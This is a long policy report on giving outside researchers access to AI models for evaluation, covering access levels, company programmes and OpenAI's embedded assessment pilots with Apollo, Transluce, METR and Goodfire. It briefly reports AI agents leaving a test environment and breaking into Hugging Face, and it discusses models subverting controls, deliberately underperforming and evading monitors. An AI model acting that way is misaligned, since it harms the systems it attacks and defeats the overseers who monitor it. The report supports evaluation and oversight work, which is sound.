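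The proposal gives stronger evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Much of the evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. At a workshop that October, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of abandoned research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He also said that existing protections covered tests of software security but might not cover researchers testing for discrimination or harmful advice.

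The 2024 findings may be out of date, since a company can rewrite its terms at any time. Researchers planning a study have to check each developer's terms when the work begins, and get written permission if a test might break them. A safe harbour also provides only part of what validity research needs. Researchers would still need funding for compute, continued access to old model versions and access to model internals.

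Developers' goodwill still matters for research that the terms allow. The laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the study. A team with worse relations with those companies would probably have had to run a different trial.

### What academics do well, and what gets in their way

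The strongest academic contribution so far has been to bring in methods from fields that have studied measurement for much longer. Besides Campbell and Fiske's approach, Desai and colleagues used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They tested whether a single underlying ability could predict models' answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. For knowledge and reasoning benchmarks it nearly could, since allowing a second ability improved the predictions by only 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who reports separate scores for knowledge and reasoning may therefore be measuring mostly the same ability twice. For refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, allowing a second ability improved the predictions by 0.062, so those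 do seem to be different things.

Academics who work with public models are not held back by launch deadlines or confidential contracts, but formal publication takes a long time. The review of 445 benchmarks, published in November 2025, covered papers only up to 2024. Preprints help a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, came out as a preprint in April 2025. LMArena had already replied in detail and promised new rules by the time the paper was presented as a poster at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

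Academic career incentives are harder to fix. Researchers are more likely to build a reputation by creating a new benchmark than by carefully showing that an old one still works. Bean and colleagues found more new benchmark papers each year, but only 35.2% of the papers compared their results with another benchmark of a similar ability. Maintaining a test and rechecking it on every generation of models would be more useful than many of these new benchmarks, but that work is hard to publish.

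Academics aren't always independent of the industry either. Three of the eleven researchers behind the study of 56 benchmarks worked at Microsoft Research, and the first author did part of the work there as an intern. Another acknowledged support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and from public and charitable funders. One member of the Oxford-led team had a grant from Meta for research on evaluation. The laboratory trial was funded by Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

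None of this seems to have softened the published findings, several of which are awkward for the companies. Industry money could have a larger effect on which studies get started. That effect would be much harder to detect, because other researchers can use the published data and code to recheck an analysis, but not to find out which questions went unstudied for lack of funding.

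## What access would let academics study evaluation validity?

Lack of access also prevents some studies. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models. Others could observe what a model did but couldn't work out why, because they knew too little about its design and training.

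At the time, many tests of capabilities and safety required only prompting a model and reading its responses, preferably after some fine-tuning. The interviewees thought studying models' internal workings was also important, but disagreed about how achievable it was.

Bucknall and Trager proposed that developers offer trusted researchers a "research API", a programming interface with more functions than customers get. It would show the probabilities behind each response, allow fine-tuning and come with more information about the model. Developers would also keep old versions available after releasing new ones and let researchers compare "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. These last two features matter especially for validity. For example, if two models differ only in how much chemistry their training included, and the one with more chemistry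 does much better on a test of general reasoning, the test partly measures knowledge of chemistry.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) goes further. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, summarises its argument: black-box evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs can bias the result. Without knowing the model's design, they may also misidentify the cause of its behaviour.

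Developers now offer some of this deeper access, mostly to a few chosen evaluators. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, report that companies have at various times let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, adjust how a model selects its words and see output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters and explained how they worked. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

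Developers had made less progress on version stability when *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six of them. Most did not make it clear enough which version a researcher was using, or keep that version stable.

### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to make it concrete by considering model access, model information and time separately. Information covers the training data, the set-up of the deployed system, the developer's own evaluations and the safeguards. They then combine these dimensions into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

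| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, plus checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning and a switch for the safety filters | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any chosen goal and full access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds tool configurations and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports and transcripts |
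| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

(A system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. Gradients show how small changes to the weights would affect its output.)

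The last two standards in the Code are more demanding than the first. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum and think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach today. However, a developer that follows best practice doesn't automatically comply with the Code, and Charnock and colleagues accept that others may interpret the Code differently.

Developers don't always offer even AL1. The few days that UK AISI and Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of it, and academics usually get even less. An academic with an ordinary account and an evaluator at AL1 both have black-box access, but the academic can't choose an earlier checkpoint, use a helpful-only version or switch off the filters.

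The new labels could become ambiguous too. Hurel and colleagues adopt them to give everyone a common vocabulary, but their AL3 includes access to the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues don't list the weights, and point out that evaluators can use white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers would find it much harder to agree to hand over weights than to provide such an interface.

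### What validity research needs beyond the levels

Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for testing one model's dangerous capabilities before its release. Validity researchers usually need several models and much more time.

None of the three levels requires a developer to preserve a model snapshot. Charnock and colleagues say that replication depends on sustained access to the same model, but the checkpoints in AL1 could become unavailable once the evaluation ends. A useful snapshot also has to include filters and other added components, because a new filter can alter a score even if the model stays the same. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that developers keep these components stable and disclose changes to them.

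A research API can also threaten validity, because a company might, even by accident, give researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore advise anyone who evaluates the safety of a deployed model to use the public interface. A team that needs deeper access could run part of its test through both interfaces and compare the results.

Researchers also need item-level results, which show how a model did on each task, because they can't correct a total score for faulty tasks without them. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 coding tasks and model B passes 57. Reviewers later find that 20 of the tasks are faulty, and A passed 12 of those while B passed four. On the 80 sound tasks, A passed 48 (60%) and B passed 53 (66%), so B did better.

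In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, outsiders see item-level results from a developer's own tests only at AL3, which includes full reports and transcripts. But a list of passes and failures on a retired benchmark reveals far less than a transcript of a model planning a cyberattack, so developers could publish item-level scores for many tests without granting anyone AL3.

### Who would grant the access?

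Most academics now depend on company programmes for access. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, to study subjects such as mitigating AI risks, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. OpenAI especially wants to support researchers with limited money, but at a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, the credits would buy only 200 million tokens, enough for two full attempts at UK AISI's simulated company network. The credits also work only with publicly available models.

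Anthropic gives free credits for work on safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). According to a 2025 version of the page, the programme was high-volume and Anthropic could not offer non-public or experimental models through it. Such programmes can pay for testing whether a score changes when the prompts change, but they don't provide a helpful-only version of the model.

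The largest offers are for academics who want to use AI in their work. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes one that lasts through 2027 for researchers in science and mathematics. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists three subscriptions per team for up to 12 months, for applications opening on 23 November 2026. A chat subscription helps with writing code or checking a proof but is poorly suited to running a benchmark thousands of times.

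Companies can also exclude evaluation research from the access they offer. In 2024 Anthropic gave ten researchers access through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US public programme. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, this access was for climate projects and excluded research on Claude. Through the same pilot, OpenAI offered $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society.

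Researchers planning long studies need to know how long their access will last. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared the public terms of ten academic access programmes, six of them run by AI developers. Six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about how researchers used it or what they achieved. Lavinda had AI models classify the documents in two separate passes, which disagreed on some judgements but produced the same totals for both of these findings.

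Universities can also delay projects. Lavinda, a chemist, had received 25 seats for a research team at a US university that requires staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether the team could use the seats and had no substantive answer 18 days later. One case can't show how common such delays are, but a university would probably take longer to approve a model that will help with hacking.

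Harrington and Vermeulen object to company programmes mainly because developers choose the researchers. A company can favour projects that match its priorities or pose little commercial threat. Their report, which the Mozilla Foundation supported, recommends an independent mediator to vet researchers, distribute credits and authorise deeper access. A public body or an industry-funded organisation could fill this role. They also describe an earlier proposal for a review board that would only make recommendations to developers. Companies would accept such a board more readily, but they could still refuse an awkward study.

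A public research facility would provide computers and engineers as well as permission. Harrington and Vermeulen mention a proposed National Deep Inference Facility in the United States, where researchers could run audits on large models. It could preserve open-weight models for as long as researchers need them. It would need the developer's consent to host a closed model, so it could provide compute more easily than access.

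A legal right of access would remove the developer's veto. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act as a model. That article lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. An independent advisory body may help the regulator vet applications.

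By February 2024, the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had used Article 40 to ask Microsoft for data that included public use of Copilot, its assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Such requests can cover an AI model only if a very large platform has built it into a product. The likely candidates in 2024 were Microsoft, Google and Meta. Experience with social media also suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on official data alone. Harrington and Vermeulen report that data outsiders collected themselves was more accurate and timely than data from platforms' research interfaces.

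A similar law for AI would have to go further than Article 40 to support validity research. It would have to let researchers run new experiments and require companies to preserve old models, because a right of access to existing records does neither. The exception for confidential information could also be a serious obstacle, since developers treat most of what validity researchers would request as confidential.

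The EU's Code may offer a quicker way to get one thing researchers need, which is access to helpful-only versions of released models. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as requiring signatories to give external evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the written reasoning those versions produce, for monitoring after release. If academics qualified as external evaluators, they could study these versions without a new law.

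### A study of whether a cyber score predicts success

Suppose a university team studies whether a hacking benchmark predicts success against defended networks. The team tests each model on the benchmark and then against five simulated networks whose defenders react to intrusions.

The number of models limits this study more than the number of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r between benchmark scores and success rates at the usual 5% level, the team needs roughly

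n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

models. For a strong correlation of 0.7, that comes to 14. For a correlation of 0.5, it is about 29. Even with 14 models and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval would run from 0.27 to 0.90. Testing four models a thousand times each wouldn't solve this. Neither would 14 checkpoints of a single model, because they share most of their training and so don't provide 14 independent pieces of evidence.

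With ten attempts on each network, the team would make 50 attempts per model and 700 in all. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of each model's success rate would be at most about seven percentage points. At a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt, the runs would use up to 14 billion tokens, which would cost $70,000 at the hypothetical price of $5 per million. At the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI allowed, the cost could reach $350,000.

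| Need | What it means in this study | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 14 fixed models with unchanged filters and settings, kept for a year after publication | Downloaded copies of open-weight models; a contract or law for closed ones |
| Variants | The public and helpful-only versions of each closed model | A mediator, with the developer's consent; perhaps the EU's Code |
| Logs | Complete transcripts, a record of every filter intervention and item-level benchmark scores | The team's own runs; the developer for its internal records |
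| Compute | Up to 14 billion tokens, plus machines for the networks | A public facility or a large grant |
| Time | 12 months, about six of them with the models | Any route with a guaranteed term |
| Publication | Freedom to publish any result after a 30-day security check | A mediator's standard contract or a law |

The team needs the helpful-only version of each closed model to measure how skill on the benchmark relates to skill against defenders, without refusals affecting the results. It also needs the public version to measure how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

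The security check should cover only details that would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a filter. If the developer could also object to the study's conclusion, it would have an incentive to block the study when its preferred benchmark predicted nothing. The research team could reduce later disputes by publishing its analysis plan before the first run.

None of the company programmes described above could provide everything the study needs. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hurel and colleagues describe, gives vetted security researchers more permissive models to speed up defensive work. It might solve the problem of refusals, but not those of snapshots or cost. A mediator working with a public facility could come much closer if several developers agreed to take part. Without their agreement, researchers could get access to the closed models only through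 a legal right.

Even a successful study would leave uncertainty about real attacks, because simulated defenders may react differently from real ones. The team could reduce this uncertainty by arranging authorised attacks on real companies or by comparing scores with developers' records of real misuse. However, Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers shared no information about usage trends. Users also expect their conversations to stay private, so researchers would probably have to work with summaries or under strict privacy controls.

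### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting deeper access. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues note that even evaluators who see only output probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's architecture, which companies treat as a trade secret. People who evaluate models for several companies could also pass on technical knowledge unintentionally.

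In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated how much each type of access could contribute to different security failures, such as model theft or leaked passwords. They call the ratings indicative. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the highest overall risk, because an attacker could remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour. They rated sending prompts and seeing evaluation results as the lowest.

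These ratings are encouraging for validity research, much of which requires item-level results and stable versions but no changes to a model. But evaluation results received one high rating, for accidental exposure. If a list of the dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse leaked, attackers would know where to start. Researchers could lower that risk by publishing the scores and keeping the most dangerous questions private.

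The framework pairs each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Evaluators would work in environments that prevent them from exporting the model. Their accounts would expire automatically, and their sessions would be logged. Contracts would protect intellectual property and require evaluators to report dangerous discoveries to the developer within a set number of hours. They could also include safe-harbour terms for good-faith research.

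But some of these controls would damage a validity study. If a contract requires the team to destroy its data, nobody can recheck the transcripts after publication. If access expires at the end of the first analysis, the team can't run extra tests that a reviewer requests. A mediator could keep the transcripts in a secure environment, let other vetted researchers inspect them there and renew access for replications. Small university groups might also fail a security assessment that a specialist evaluator would pass, so letting them work on the mediator's machines would help.

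Staff time is a harder constraint. Setting up secure access requires staff with the right experience, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not have enough of them. They suggest common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a dedicated liaison for each evaluation. This may work for a handful of evaluators, but academic research involves many more projects. If 200 teams each needed ten hours of help, a developer would need to provide 2,000 hours, or more than a year of one employee's time. Companies with thousands of employees could spare that time, though the work might fall on the few engineers who understand the internal systems. A mediator could handle vetting and routine questions for all the developers.

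Privacy-preserving tools could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a model while hiding the model from the researcher and the test questions from the developer. Enclaves could also help institutes that worry about developers logging their questions. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular snapshot without disclosing the weights.

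Harrington and Vermeulen describe a simpler method proposed by Andrew Trask and colleagues. The researcher writes and tests code on a mock model with mock data. The developer then runs the code on the real system, and the researcher downloads the results. This method should suit a fixed analysis, such as comparing scores before and after removing faulty questions. It is less suitable for exploratory work, because a researcher who gets a strange result may need to look at the raw output to explain it.

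The more advanced tools are not ready for routine use on frontier models. Charnock and colleagues say the tools probably need to become more efficient on very large computations and easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, still need all parties to be online at once, which would be awkward in a study lasting months. The tools also protect against only some risks. An enclave can keep the weights secret but can't stop a researcher from publishing a dangerous method that the model produced.

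### What open-weight models can replace

Academics can avoid most of these difficulties by studying open-weight models, which they can keep, inspect and fine-tune without asking anyone. The main drawback is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months in 2026.

A four-month lag matters little for a long study. If a team spends a year testing the best closed model available at the start, that model is 12 months old when the study ends. If the team tests an open-weight model instead, the results would describe roughly the level that closed models had reached 16 months earlier. But four months is the overall gap, and the gap in hacking or biology could be much larger.

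Open-weight models are well suited to studying evaluation methods. Researchers can measure how much a score changes with different prompts, tools or scoring rules, and other teams can repeat the work exactly. Comparing a model's performance when prompted and after fine-tuning also shows how much ability a test has missed. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods have already proved useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible deliberate underperformance in open models. A team could also check a model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test, even if its written reasoning contains none.

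However, researchers can't use these models to find out whether a developer got the best performance from its own closed model, or whether that model had seen the test questions. Downloaded models also lack the filters and monitoring that a developer runs on its servers. The weights don't come with the training data, so researchers can check directly for leaked questions only if the developer has published the data as well.

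Open-weight models are also of little use for studying abilities they don't have. If all of them fail on every defended network, the university team can't tell whether the benchmark predicts success, because there are no successes to predict. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped projects, including some on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

The university team could run 11 open-weight models at a public facility, estimate how benchmark scores relate to success against defenders, and publish predictions for three closed models before testing them. It would need special access to only three of the 14 models, which would reduce the cost to developers and the number of security agreements. Three accurate predictions would be too few to show that the relationship holds for closed models in general. But if a closed model broke into far more networks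 than predicted, its developer would have a strong reason to stop treating a low benchmark score as evidence of safety.

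## Can outside evaluators be independent of the developers that admit them?

A university team can buy compute and download open-weight models, but it needs a developer's consent to study a closed model in depth. Evaluators who work inside the company need far more from it, including accounts, data and permission to talk to staff. Their independence depends on who pays them, who chooses the questions and who controls publication.

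An evaluator can be financially independent of a developer without having full control over what it publishes. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. An academic who studies public models on a developer's grant is in roughly the opposite position, because the developer pays but usually can't stop publication.

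### The AEF-1 standard and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, publishes a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

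Under AEF-1, the developer of the system being tested must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, according to the text quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Other conflicts of interest need only be clearly disclosed, including a competitor's shares in the evaluator and staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator with an employee who also worked at OpenAI could therefore apparently test an OpenAI model and meet the standard by disclosing the overlap.

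On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter with broader demands, and more than 100 people signed it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for outsiders who work inside a developer:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or pay them according to what they find.
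- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
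- The company should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should get the access that senior employees doing comparable work have, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

An evaluator could charge a developer a fixed price and still meet the letter's first condition. The exception for intellectual property is wide, because a developer could claim it for almost any detail of how it trains or monitors a model. The time limit may therefore protect publication better than the list of permitted reasons.

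The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who signed in a personal capacity, and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and Vals AI. Organisations like these stand to gain work and influence if developers admit more evaluators. That is a reason to be wary of the call for more embedding. It is a much weaker reason to be wary of the conditions, because several of them restrict the evaluators themselves.

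### What Anthropic and OpenAI set up

The letter came after Anthropic had pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access and Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to thezvi.

Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company that it pays and with which it has other business. The fee would be compatible with the letter if it didn't depend on the findings, but the other business would not be if it is significant. A consulting company with several contracts could lose much more than the evaluation fee by writing a harsh report. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic that autumn was more independent financially, but Anthropic still redacted much of the evidence.

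OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI did not mention Altman's September promise, and thezvi took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

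The four agreements cover different questions and give the assessors different access. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff |
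| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own software |

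(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions, but only within a single training run. For that run, it can set its own priorities, decide which records to search and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The two had also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but had not settled its scope.

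Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. These contributions give OpenAI some influence over how much testing Transluce can do, although Transluce doesn't profit from them.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally (interpretability), is by design the least independent of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to debug and improve models, although it also plans to publish what it learns. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an outside check in the same sense as the other three.

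### Apollo's terms

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims. In both, it will explain its methods and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

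Apollo can look only at models, periods and questions that it has agreed with OpenAI (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). This limit matters most for the claim about internal use, which is that something never happened. If a model had made one attempt in the previous ten months, with each month equally likely, and Apollo could examine two of those months, it would have only a one-in-five chance of having the right records, and it might still miss the attempt when reading them.

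OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. But it agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

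Allowing OpenAI to remove details only for reasons other than embarrassment is better than giving it a general right to approve a report, but this limit is still hard to enforce. Suppose Apollo plants dangerous actions as a test and finds that OpenAI's monitoring misses a third of them. The details would embarrass OpenAI and also help a model or an attacker evade the monitor, so OpenAI could honestly ask to remove most of them. Apollo would help readers considerably if it kept the miss rate and removed only the descriptions of the missed actions.

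The terms for conversations with employees are stricter. Apollo may speak to staff OpenAI has selected. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

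For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for three days during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for a three-day gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it and those days fell outside the agreed period, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. Readers wouldn't know whether the refusal concerned a serious failure or an engineer's faulty memory.

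The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong and a private remark isn't strong evidence. But an evaluator with full editorial control could publish the remark with a warning about its reliability. Under Apollo's terms, the company the remark is about decides whether readers see it, unless Apollo can find the evidence elsewhere.

Transluce also has editorial control over its report, but with a restriction that Apollo's published terms don't mention. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Those results may matter most, because METR found at Anthropic that unreleased models can be improving faster than released ones. A report limited to released models may therefore describe an earlier stage of the technology.

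OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also get the unredacted findings, so managers can't easily hide a problem from it, although they can keep much of the evidence from everyone else.

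### Is this employee-level access?

The critics and at least one assessor, Transluce, agree that the assessors have less access than an employee. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she added that staff help outsiders find their blind spots.

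The choice of questions is also open to objection, because none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. According to thezvi, that check is an embedded evaluator's primary job. Even if Apollo established that a model never tried to escape its controls, no one would learn from that whether OpenAI had skipped a required test before releasing it.

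Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the arrangements with the ideal METR had described a month earlier, in which evaluators would have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. The article is openly hostile, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the terms largely matches the assessors' own.

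In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had very little time to investigate. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

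The investigation that preceded the November pilots involved three people for six days, or at most 18 working days on site. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days over four months. The pilots fall well short of Altman's promise, but Apollo's, at least, is much more substantial than the earlier investigation.

In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

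OpenAI is right that there are no settled standards, but that doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. A company doesn't need an industry standard to know roughly what its own employees can see. The lack of precedent better justifies starting with small pilots. Transluce plans a follow-up with broader access in early 2027, which will be an early test of whether OpenAI intends to go further.

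Giving evaluators the same access as employees would not settle whether they can publish their findings. An employee may be able to read every message about a failed safety test but not be allowed to publish anything about it. Deeper access makes evaluators better informed, but they need separate rights to choose their questions and publish the answers.

### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, who leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

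The three have since criticised the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, and they think its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left the company, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer."

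The researchers know more than most people about how OpenAI works with outsiders, but they have a grievance against it. Their prediction that the terms will hide problems is plausible from the terms alone, so readers can accept it without settling the dispute about the dismissals. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about confidential information and still have made the new programme's terms too restrictive.

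The dismissals could affect the pilots either way. An employee on Apollo's approved list now knows that colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders. If employees can't tell where helpful candour becomes misconduct, their safest course is to answer only what the assessor asks. Apollo's reports could then be accurate but leave out a problem that nobody volunteered. OpenAI could reduce this risk by writing down what approved employees may disclose and promising not to punish them for disclosures within those limits.

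### Shared funders and former colleagues

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and persistent critic of the AI Evaluator Forum, thinks the evaluators are too close to the industry. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between all three. He traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that funds a good deal of work on catastrophic risks from AI.

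Bak-Coleman's examples include Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at a charity and two research organisations that Bak-Coleman connects to effective altruism. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that inspected those companies.

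People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and after reading it he published a second criticism. AEF-1 covers staff's current employment with the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent employment or job offers. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives three cases. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic around the time METR assessed Anthropic's research, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI, which lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to its report on risks at four developers, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits his recent employment at OpenAI.

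The cases show that the checklist misses relevant conflicts, but not that anyone hid a conflict or changed a result. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the Anthropic job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR evidently told readers more than the standard required. METR also reported publicly that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, which is hard to explain if METR simply wanted to please Anthropic.

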